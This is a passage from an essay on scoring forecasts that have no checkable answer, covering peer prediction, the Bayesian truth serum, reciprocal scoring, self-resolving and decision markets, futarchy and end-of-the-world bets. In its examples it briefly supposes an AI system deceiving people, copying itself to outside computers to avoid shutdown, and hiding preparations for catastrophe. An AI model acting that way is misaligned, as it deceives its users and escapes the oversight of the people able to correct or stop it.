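Suppose the real situation is C, so both analysts are certain that the system deceived someone. The first analyst thinks B is more likely than C, by 58% to 42%. In B, the second analyst would lean slightly towards an error (53%), and would say so if she answered honestly. The first analyst is therefore more likely to match her by answering "error". The second analyst can follow this reasoning and concludes that her colleague will answer "error" in every situation, so she does too.

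Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the analysts lose money according to the squared gap between their forecasts, the same reasoning leads both towards 60%, the probability of deception before either had seen any evidence.

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no scheme for paying for unverifiable answers can guarantee anything better than common knowledge unless it makes assumptions about people's private information. Such schemes also can't realistically avoid equilibria in which the answers reveal nothing, such as everyone always saying "yes". Designers have therefore had to choose which assumptions to make about forecasters, and tried to make the uninformative equilibria less attractive.

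### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a scheme for product reviews called peer prediction. It uses each buyer's report to forecast what another buyer will report, then pays the first buyer according to how accurate the forecast was.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer is satisfied with a good product 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied buyer suspects that the product is bad, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the organiser paid her for matching the next report, she would claim to be satisfied.

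Under peer prediction, she says only whether she was satisfied, and the organiser does the rest:

1. The organiser calculates the chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, given her report. This is 54% if she reports dissatisfaction and 71% if she reports satisfaction.
2. The next buyer reports.
3. The organiser scores the calculated forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the next buyer's actual report.

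If the next buyer is honest, the dissatisfied buyer expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying. Telling the truth scores better because 54% is her real belief about the next buyer, and a proper scoring rule pays most, on average, for real beliefs. The organiser can add a constant to every payment so that nobody loses money, and can multiply all the payments so that they justify the effort of examining the product carefully.

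Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but the buyers could score higher by colluding. If they all report satisfaction regardless of their experience, the organiser assigns a 71% probability to a report that is certain to occur, and each buyer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34. Lehmann notes that the honest equilibrium of such a scheme does not necessarily give the highest scores.

The organiser also needs to know the figures of 50%, 85% and 45%, and the buyers must agree with them. An online shop can estimate them from past reviews. To use peer prediction for machine consciousness, an organiser would have to know the experts' hit rate and false-alarm rate, which nobody can measure. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) nevertheless apply peer prediction to evaluating and training language models on tasks that lack strong supervision.

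### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced a scoring method that the organiser can use without these figures. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted.

Suppose 30% of consciousness researchers say a certain machine is conscious, and on average they had predicted that 20% would. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen under output agreement. Respondents earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

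The scheme rewards honesty if people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. In the product example, a dissatisfied buyer expects 46% of other buyers to be dissatisfied, while a satisfied buyer expects only 29%. The dissatisfied buyer therefore expects her true answer to be more common than the average prediction. The same argument applies to the satisfied buyer, so each expects to do best by telling the truth, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

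Lehmann notes that the organiser needs a large group, since a prediction that one person in 16 will say "yes" is hard to check with fewer than 16 people. Lehmann adds that the first question must offer a fixed set of answers rather than ask for a probability, and that respondents can still collude. The biggest limit for our purposes is that the truth serum rewards people for saying what they think. This is useful for finding out how many researchers believe a machine is conscious, but all of them could answer honestly and still be wrong.

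A later variation, choice-matching, adds a second question that the organiser can check. In Lehmann's illustration, the organiser asks what share of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and also whether a company will reach a certain fusion milestone by 2030. The organiser groups people by their answers about 2100. Each person's reward depends partly on her own accuracy about the milestone and partly on the average accuracy of her group. A fusion sceptic expects other sceptics to be right about the milestone, so she wants to be in their group and has a reason to answer the first question honestly. This only works if people's beliefs about the two questions are correlated. If people who disagree about machine consciousness make the same forecasts about AI welfare laws, for example, they have no reason to prefer one group to another.

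### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed proper proxy scoring in 2017. It scores each forecast as if the outcome were a combination of other people's forecasts, such as their mean. The mean of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast, so it can serve as a rough substitute for the truth.

As with a panel's verdict, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean she expects. That mean matches her own belief if she expects the others' errors to cancel out, but not if she expects them to fall mostly in one direction. Lehmann notes that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme does not fully guarantee honesty, and intended it mainly for ordinary forecasting.

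Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for forecasting policy effects and far-off events. To make the crowd's forecast worth predicting, the organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two independent teams. Each forecaster then predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer she gets.

To show how this could go wrong, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can give one of three answers:

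- 0, which takes no effort
- 100 million, which takes a quick internet search
- 500 million, which takes serious modelling

Anna, Bob and Charlie win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise. There are three simple equilibria, one for each answer. If Bob and Charlie both say 0, Anna would lose the prize by saying anything else, even if she had done the modelling and knew that 0 was absurd.

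The lazy equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that the group contains a good-faith forecaster who always does the work, even if they don't know that it is Anna. They must also expect anyone who does the work to reach the same answer, and the prize must be large enough to justify the effort. Since Anna will say 500 million whatever the others do, Bob and Charlie can win only if they do the modelling and say 500 million too.

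This argument assumes that the prize requires everyone to agree, but reciprocal scoring doesn't work that way in practice. If Anna's 49 teammates all say 100 million, their team's median is 100 million, so members of the other team do best by saying 100 million and ignoring her. Forecasters need to believe that most of the other team, not just one known idealist, is trying to forecast accurately, so the choice of forecasters is crucial. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that if a tournament contains many weak forecasters, the strong ones will correctly predict their poor answers and everyone will converge on those.

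Forecasters may also leave out evidence they think the other team lacks, such as an untranslated article in an obscure language. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster can then safely use it, as long as whoever finds it also persuades her teammates that it matters. Collusion is harder to rule out, because a forecaster could phone someone on the other team and agree on a number. Organisers can make this more difficult by running several teams online and keeping their members mostly anonymous.

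### A market that settles itself

Reciprocal scoring keeps the two teams apart, so neither can learn from the other's forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which forecasters build on one another's reports and the final forecast settles the payments. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts, and reports a probability once.
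2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the last report takes the place of the outcome. Earlier traders earn or lose money according to whether they moved the forecast towards it or away from it.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

If a trader moves the forecast from q₀ to q and the last report is r, her payment is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

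Suppose a forecaster moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the last report is 0.8. She earns 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.269 − 0.102 = 0.167. In a market with a real outcome, the same move would earn ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 if the answer were yes and lose 0.511 if it were no. The self-resolving market pays the average of these two amounts, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 to match the last report. She would roughly break even if the last report were 0.6, and would lose 0.087 if it were 0.5.

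The flat fee and the random closing address a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed in chains of reviewers who are each scored against the next. The last reviewer has nobody after her, so she has no reason to be honest. The reviewer before her then has no reason either, and the problem can spread back through the whole chain. Miller and colleagues suggested scoring the last few reviewers against one another in a ring, with their reports hidden until all of them had finished. In the self-resolving market, traders don't know when they report whether they will be among the last few. If the market closes with probability 2% after each report and the last ten traders receive the flat fee, it will attract 50 traders on average, and each has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of receiving a payment that depends on her forecast.

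The flat fee also protects against traders who would mislead their successors. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% and a trader whose evidence could support either 49% or 99%. Her evidence turns out to support 49%. Only one more trader will follow, with hardly any evidence of her own. If the earlier trader honestly reports 49%, the last trader will report about the same, and the earlier trader will earn almost nothing. If the earlier trader claims 99%, the last trader will believe her and report about 99%, and the earlier trader will earn about 0.64.

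This trick becomes less effective as more traders follow, because their evidence outweighs the false report. Suppose each trader's evidence points to yes with probability 0.7 if the target proposition is true and 0.3 if it is false. By the paper's formula, once 45 more traders have reported, a trader's expected value for the last forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. With weaker evidence, at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula requires 149 more traders. Fewer might be enough to make lying unprofitable, since a trader who lies also risks giving a forecast further from a well-informed final one.

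### What the proof establishes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough traders follow each trader who is scored. A trader who expects everyone else to be honest, and believes the reports she has seen, can only lose by lying. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Traders are rational and risk-neutral, and this is common knowledge.
- They have a common prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities and agree on what each piece of evidence would imply.
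- Different pieces of evidence lead to different beliefs, so traders can work out from a forecast what its author saw.
- Their evidence is independent given the truth. Once we know whether the target proposition is true, one trader's evidence tells us nothing more about another's.
- Every trader's evidence is at least slightly informative, and none of it is conclusive.

Only the last of these goes beyond what theorists usually assume for a market with a real outcome. But the proof also assumes that evidence is free, so it doesn't show that traders would do costly research.

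The market has other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the opening forecast, but every scored trader would then earn zero because nobody had improved on it. This is an advantage over output agreement, where people who ignore the question can collect the full reward. Traders could also all swap "yes" and "no" and earn as much as they would by reporting honestly, but it is hard to see how they would coordinate on this.

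*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) proposes a different design, in which traders use play money and a random draw settles the market. If the final price is 0.8, the draw has an 80% chance of coming up "yes". A trader who thinks the price is too low can buy first, then publish her reasons to try to persuade others and raise the final price. Readers can see the arguments behind the forecast, and traders need not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. However, a trader profits from a persuasive argument even if it is unsound.

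### Does the price have anything behind it?

In a simpler design by the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, trading stops at a random time and the closing price settles every share. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that traders with no obvious strategy to follow will tend to be truthful, because people prefer to tell the truth. Lehmann sees no other reason to expect such a market to work. A share in a company has some value even if nobody wants to buy it, because the company may pay dividends. Lehmann objects that a market settled by its own closing price has no such fundamental value and amounts to a bubble.

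Srinivasan and colleagues answer this objection. If the last trader can draw on many independent pieces of evidence, her forecast will probably be close to the truth, so predicting her forecast is nearly the same as predicting the truth. On this view, the shares get their value from the evidence that later traders will bring. This is a good answer when the assumptions hold, but the organiser cannot tell from the market itself whether they held, because nobody checks the final forecast against anything.

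Forecasts can be tied more firmly to the truth when a question will eventually have an answer. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's proposal for forecasting whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Traders today would predict the price in a market five years from now, traders in that market would predict the price in the next, and so on until traders in 2095 predict the actual figures. Traders in each market would be rewarded within five years, and the last market would tie the whole chain to the outcome. A similar chain about machine consciousness would have no outcome to settle the last market unless researchers agreed on a test.

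### When everyone shares a mistaken theory

Suppose ten traders in a self-resolving market all believe that fluent talk about feelings is twice as likely to come from a conscious machine as from an unconscious one. The market opens at 20%. Each trader reads a different conversation in which the machine talks fluently about its feelings, and each doubles the odds. The forecast rises to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, and reaches 99.6% after the tenth trader.

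If the theory is wrong, and machines learn to talk this way whether or not they are conscious, the ten conversations are no evidence and the forecast should have stayed at 20%. But if the first trader's payment depends on the last report, she still earns 0.51 for moving the forecast from 20% to 33%. A sceptic who moved it from 50% back to 20% would lose 0.91 if the others ignored her and still finished at 99.6%.

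These traders reason correctly from a common prior and would see nothing wrong with their market, but their prior includes a false theory of how consciousness affects behaviour. The proof shows that traders will honestly pool their evidence as they interpret it, but it assumes that they interpret it correctly. In an ordinary market, traders with a bad theory eventually lose money to those with a better one, whereas here they profit from it. Adding more traders with the same theory only makes the forecast more confident.

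Rival theories cause a different problem. Suppose half the traders accept global workspace theory and give a 90% probability that a certain machine is conscious, while the other half accept integrated information theory and give 5%. The two camps don't have a common prior, so they would still disagree after sharing all their evidence. A trader who thinks the last report is equally likely to come from either camp, and will reflect that camp's view, does best by reporting 47.5%, whichever theory she accepts. The forecast would then mainly measure the relative size of the two camps. Lehmann likewise questions whether philosophers have the noisy signals of a shared truth that most of these schemes need.

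An organiser can reduce this problem by asking for a separate forecast under each theory, such as the probability that the machine is conscious if global workspace theory is correct. Traders who disagree about the theories could still agree on what each implies about a given machine, so it would be worth pooling their evidence about its design. The organiser would still need a probability for each theory, and paying traders to agree on those probabilities would bring back the original problem.

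## Theory: conditional questions and bets that pay out in only some futures

Separate forecasts under each theory of consciousness require conditional questions, which are void if their condition fails. But the condition "if global workspace theory is correct" is as hard to check as machine consciousness itself. The question "If researchers agree on a test for consciousness by 2035, will an AI system have passed it?" is more practical, because anyone can check whether researchers have agreed.

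### How voiding changes the forecast

The blogger Dynomight illustrates the rule in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) with a bet on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on Dynomight giving up the pseudonym. Suppose a trader buys a contract for 12 cents. If Dynomight stays pseudonymous, she gets her 12 cents back. If Dynomight gives up the pseudonym, she receives $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing otherwise. She can gain or lose money only in futures where the condition holds, so she should ignore other futures when deciding what to pay.

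The same is true of a forecaster graded by a Brier score. If C is the condition, c is her probability of T given C, and she reports r, then her expected penalty is P(C) × [c(1 − c) + (r − c)²], which is smallest when r = c. She therefore reports c, which differs from P(T) whenever learning that C holds would change her probability of T.

The clause on what happens if no decisive evidence appears can also make a question conditional without its writer noticing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is deceptive. She expects a 10% chance of decisive evidence by the deadline if the system is deceptive and a 2% chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 such systems, evidence would show that 50 of the 500 deceptive ones are deceptive and that 10 of the 500 honest ones are honest. The other 940 cases would stay open.

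If the organiser voids the open cases, only 60 count, and the system is deceptive in 50 of them, so the honest forecast is 50/60, or 83%. If open cases settle "no" by default, all 1,000 count and 50 settle "yes", so the honest forecast is 5%. If they settle "yes" by default, it is 99%.

| Belief that the system is deceptive | Forecast if open cases are void | Forecast if they settle "no" | Forecast if they settle "yes" |
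|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 1% | 98.2% |
| 30% | 68% | 3% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 83% | 5% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 92% | 7% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% | 99.8% |

Voiding the question when no evidence appears multiplies the forecaster's odds by five, the ratio of the chance of evidence if the proposition is true (10%) to the chance if it is false (2%). Resolving the question "no" by default instead multiplies her probability by 10%. Readers can tell which rule produced the number they see only by checking the resolution criteria.

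An organiser cannot recover a forecaster's belief by asking both whether decisive evidence will appear (6%) and whether it will show deception if it does (83%). These answers imply a 5% chance that evidence exposes the system and a 1% chance that evidence clears it. A forecaster who is only 20% sure that the system is deceptive would give the same answers if she expected evidence with probability 25% for a deceptive system and 1.25% for an honest one. The organiser can conclude only that the forecaster's belief is between 5% and 99%, the forecasts under the two default rules.

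Neither rule gives her much reason to investigate. If the organiser could score her directly on whether the system is deceptive, finding out would improve her expected Brier score by 0.25. The improvement would be 0.008 under the void rule and 0.0025 under the "no" default.

### Selective verification

The distortion arises because evidence is more likely to appear in one case than the other. If it were equally likely in both, as in a random audit, voiding the unresolved cases would leave the honest forecast at 50%. In practice, investigators look hardest at systems that have already behaved suspiciously, which pushes the forecast up. But developers of honest systems may be more willing to open their records, and a competent deceiver may leave little to find, which would push the forecast down. If decisive evidence appears for 2% of deceptive systems and 10% of honest ones, the forecast under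 the void rule falls from 83% to 17%.

Ford may have run into this problem in the mid-2000s, when employees traded on whether proposed car features would attract enough customer interest if the company tested them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* recounts the results from a paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz. Features whose price fell below its starting level never reached the required interest, so traders seemed far too optimistic about them. Ford later told the researchers that it had never shown some of the features to customers, and that it may have unwound those markets instead of settling them at zero. A trader who expected a refund on any feature Ford thought too poor to test could sensibly have paid more than the feature's chance of attracting enough interest justified.

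### Conditional forecasts do not measure causes

People often ask conditional questions in pairs to find out what a policy would do. Karger and colleagues explain why this fails for a mask mandate. An organiser asks forecasters how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government imposes a mandate, and how many if it does not. A mandate may reduce deaths, but a high death toll also makes a mandate more likely. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

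Suppose the pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in either case.

| Pandemic | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate | Chance of a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400,000 | 320,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% |

If the government imposes a mandate, the pandemic is probably severe, and the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 320,000 + 0.2 × 80,000 = 272,000. If it does not, the expected number is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000. A mandate would save 50,000 lives on average, but comparing the two forecasts makes it seem to cause 112,000 extra deaths, even though both forecasts correctly answer the organiser's questions.

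Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A once we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for its probability if we bring B about. Dynomight points out that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, mostly because they are also thinner, richer and healthier, so taking vitamin D won't halve anyone's risk. People could similarly mistake a conditional forecast about an AI policy for an estimate of the policy's effect. Governments would be more likely to agree to pause AI development after a frightening incident, so forecasters might give a higher probability of catastrophe with a pause than without one, even if they all thought a pause would help.

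To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else held equal, and compare the answer with a baseline forecast. Forecasters can then ignore the political circumstances that would lead to a mandate. The policy has to be immediate because, for a mandate a year from now, forecasters would also have to predict how the world would change before then. No outcome can settle such a question, so they use reciprocal scoring.

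### Why honest decision markets need some random choices

In a decision market, the organiser uses conditional forecasts to choose an action. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who must hire one of two software developers and wants the one more likely to finish a project on time. She opens a market on each, hires whoever has the higher forecast, and voids the other market.

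The forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she only raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, the market on A is void, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she also lowers B to 69%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she expects to be paid for improving A's forecast. As *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes, the false forecast for B costs her nothing, because the market on B is now void.

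Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this if the manager always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result and showed that an organiser can make honest forecasts optimal if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Any given report would then earn either expert the same amount on average, so no payment rule can reward each of them for reporting her own belief.

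The remedy is for the manager to choose at random and divide each score by the probability of the action she took. She can still heavily favour the action with the best forecast. Suppose she hires the favourite with probability 95% and the other developer with probability 5%. An honest expert has a 5% chance of seeing A hired, but her score is then multiplied by 20, so on average she earns the full 0.01 that her correction is worth on the Brier scale. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 69%, she still expects to earn 0.01 on A but to lose 0.0121 on B, because B now has a 5% chance of being hired, and her loss would then be multiplied by 20.

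Choosing at random means the manager sometimes has to hire the developer she thinks is worse, and reducing that chance raises the most she could have to pay. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) cites both drawbacks as reasons to look for alternatives to random choice. The guarantee of honesty also depends on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that experts are risk-neutral and have no stake in the decision. They consider only one report at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others first. Random choice can't make an outcome observable either. A laboratory that picked its alignment method by lottery would still need some way to tell whether the method had worked.

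### The dispute over futarchy

Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. Voters would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would pass if traders expected higher welfare with it than without it. Dynomight argued in 2025 that the idea is fundamentally flawed because conditional markets reveal which outcomes accompany a decision, not which outcomes it causes.

One of Dynomight's examples uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and buyers of the other get their money back. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get a refund. If they discover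 that it always lands heads, she will collect $1.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were accurate. Dynomight then described a version in which the error lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser closes the market and flips a coin, and an equal chance that someone reveals what coin B is. If the decision comes first, a contract on B is worth 59 cents on average. If the revelation comes first, the contract is worth $1 with probability 59% and is otherwise refunded. A buyer therefore breaks even at about 74 cents. By the same calculation, a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents, and the organiser would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

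In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and says it arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and someone then uses it to decide. Organisers can avoid that sequence by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and by letting people with inside information trade. If the right moment is uncertain, organisers can hold a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

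In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. This does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random and should make forecasts of what happens without a policy more accurate, though forecasts of what happens with it could still be biased. One reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on random rejection specifically, since ordinary rejections would still reflect the market's information.

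Dynomight considers better timing insufficient and offers a proof that no payment formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if a low price cancels the bets. The reasoning resembles Chen and colleagues' because two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases will pay the same price.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that traders can create the bias among themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would slightly lower national welfare. If traders believe such extravagant proposals pass only when the economy is strong, they will expect high welfare in the futures where the bull is built, and their bids will help the proposal pass. Making a few decisions at random would barely weaken this link. If the proposal passes 90% of the time when the economy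 is strong, deciding 5% of cases by coin flip lowers this only to 88%.

The essay also considers settling bets only in the cases decided at random. These prices would reflect causal effects, but officials who followed them in the remaining cases would invite manipulation. If a coin flip decided 1% of cases and officials chose the higher-priced bidder in 80% of the rest, a contractor could inflate its own price and lose its stake in only 0.5% of cases, so it could afford to risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract.

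The two sides disagree mainly about how much traders still don't know when the decision is made. If prices already reflect everything that anyone knows, approval of the bull reveals nothing new about the economy, and Hanson's remedies work. The critics' case gets stronger the more that knowledge stays scattered among traders. Few conditional questions on public forecasting sites have any of Hanson's safeguards, so it is safest to read them as Dynomight recommends, as observational statistics that a decision-maker should treat with scepticism.

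### When the event destroys the reward

Some question writers specify that human extinction voids a question, though it would do so anyway. Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, has a question titled *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, which asks whether the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong about AI doom. It resolves N/A, meaning void, if every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated.

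The best report on extinction is always zero, but a forecast of alignment failure will be too low by an amount that depends on the share of failures that would kill everyone. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment will fail with probability 30%, and that half of failures would leave no survivors. She survives in 85% of futures, including 15% in which alignment fails, so she reports 15/85, or about 18%. The most lethal failures, which readers most want to know about, distort the forecast most.

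The prospect of a catastrophe can bias a forecast even if the forecaster would survive it. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely and that money would be worth a fifth as much to her afterward. An error in that future then matters a fifth as much to her, so her best report is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.9), or about 2%.

Lehmann notes that an organiser can always buy forecasts unconditionally, which removes the bias but also the reward for research.

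### Paying the pessimist first

Bettors have found a way to keep the incentive, which is for the optimist to pay in advance. In January 2017, as Caplan (2017) records in *My end-of-the-world bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human values has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The terms deal with most of the awkward cases:

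- If any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface, the world has not ended.
- If everyone still seems to be here and nothing resembling artificial general intelligence is definitely known to have happened, Caplan wins, even if an AI might be deceiving everyone.
- If a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, Caplan wins, though nobody will be left to collect.
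- If either party dies, their heirs inherit the bet.

The second clause is a default rule that makes the bet easy to settle. But the bet is about human survival, not alignment. If an AI seized power and kept some humans alive, alignment would have failed, but Yudkowsky would still owe the money.

Suppose that Yudkowsky spends the $100 at once and gives a probability p that the world will end in the specified way. The expected repayment is (1 − p) × $200. If r is the annual interest rate, after inflation, at which Yudkowsky weighs money now against money in 2030, the bet breaks even when

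(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)¹³

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

The bet therefore reflects expectations about interest rates as much as about AI. Caplan regards it as "primarily a bet" that real rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. His estimate of the danger hardly matters, because if the world ends, he would lose any other investment too.

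Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment how the bet differs from an ordinary loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This is a serious objection to inferring p from the bet's terms. Anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5% should prefer a bank loan to Caplan's $100, however likely they think doom is. Yudkowsky wrote below the post that the bet was a half-joking attempt to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets by getting him to bet on survival, and that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

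Later bets have the same weakness. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He could already borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, and repaying a €10,000 loan at that rate over the same period would have cost roughly €14,200. Colbourn said his main aim was to get people to take the danger seriously, so the extra cost is better read as spending on publicity than as a measure of his belief. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a bet in which Caplan paid a new opponent $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. That doubles the money in under four years, a real return of more than 19% a year.

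The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to keep enough money for a future the pessimist does not expect. Grilo calculated that the bet would be worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived, and judged Colbourn reliable enough. Locking the repayment away in advance would remove the risk, but the pessimist would then have to set aside €20,000 to receive €10,000, leaving them with less money to spend now than if they hadn't bet.

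In principle, an organiser could use prepayment to elicit a forecaster's exact probability, not just whether it is above or below a break-even point. Suppose the forecaster reports a probability r of extinction. The organiser pays him 100 × (r − r²/2) dollars immediately and collects 100r dollars later if humanity survives. If he believes the probability is p, he expects to gain 100 × (pr − r²/2) dollars, which is largest when r = p. For example, a forecaster who believes 10% and reports it receives $9.50 now and expects to repay $9 on average. Reporting either 0% or 20% would gain him nothing on average. The scheme ignores interest and has the same problems with loans and unpaid debts as the bets.

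### Early warning events

The other remedy is to ask about something that would happen before the catastrophe, while forecasters can still enjoy their reward. An organiser might ask whether a company will report by 2028 that one of its AI systems copied itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down. Forecasters who put the chance of such a report at 22% have no reason to report a lower number.

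The report is then a stand-in event, with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate that the organiser must estimate. An AI capable of destroying humanity may also be able to hide its preparations, which lowers the hit rate. A genuine warning may also lead governments and companies to take precautions that prevent the catastrophe, which raises the false-alarm rate. The organiser can reduce this problem by asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if nobody responds to the warning, but nobody can score that answer if people do respond.

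### A market on why things went well

In Manifold's market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be if artificial general intelligence turns out well. A copy of the page from February 2026 showed 593 traders and a leading answer, at 19%, that something "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind. Two other answers were that progress would be slow and gradual enough to solve each problem in time (18%) and that the reason would be "something wonderful" not on the list (16%).

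These probabilities are conditional on an okay outcome, so they add up to 100% however likely that outcome is. For someone who gives an okay outcome a 20% chance, the 19% implies about a 4% chance that things go well for that reason. In another version on Manifold, one answer, trading at 1%, is a joke about people who divide good outcomes into many categories and then judge good outcomes more probable.

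This question is only about good futures, so paying traders only in those futures does not bias it as it would a question about extinction. The description on Manifold counts an outcome as okay if existing humans avoid death and other awful fates, and if the future attains at least 20% of the value of the best possible outcome. Nobody knows how to measure that value, so it is hard to judge whether an outcome is okay. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Manifold If okay AGI why* asks why 20% should be okay and 0.00002% not, given the universe's vast resources.

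A judge who settled that would still have to decide why the outcome was okay. If developers trained a kind AI during a period of slow progress, both leading answers would fit, and the judge would have to choose between them by deciding what would have happened if progress had been faster. Traders also have little reason to care how the judge rules, since play money would be worth very little in a future that good. In a version where Manifold users could submit their own answers, the top two in mid-2025 were "We create a truth economy", with a link to its supporter's own market, at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%.

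## Controlled experiments on forecasting without a known answer

A theorist can prove that honest reporting is one equilibrium of a peer-scoring scheme, but not that people will settle on it. Researchers test whether people do with questions whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. They pay some participants for agreeing with others, then check everyone's accuracy against the answers. Lehmann argues that a scheme has to do better than asking people and paying them a flat fee, because an organiser can always do that, even when nobody can verify the answer.

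### Reciprocal scoring on ten short-range questions

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 deaths, oil prices and the weather. Each participant gave a best guess and four other figures to show their uncertainty, such as a number they thought the result had only a 5% chance of falling below.

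The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores against the real outcomes. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the researchers drew the winners by lot. They excluded 195 people who failed comprehension checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, leaving 1,284 participants.

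| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five figures | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
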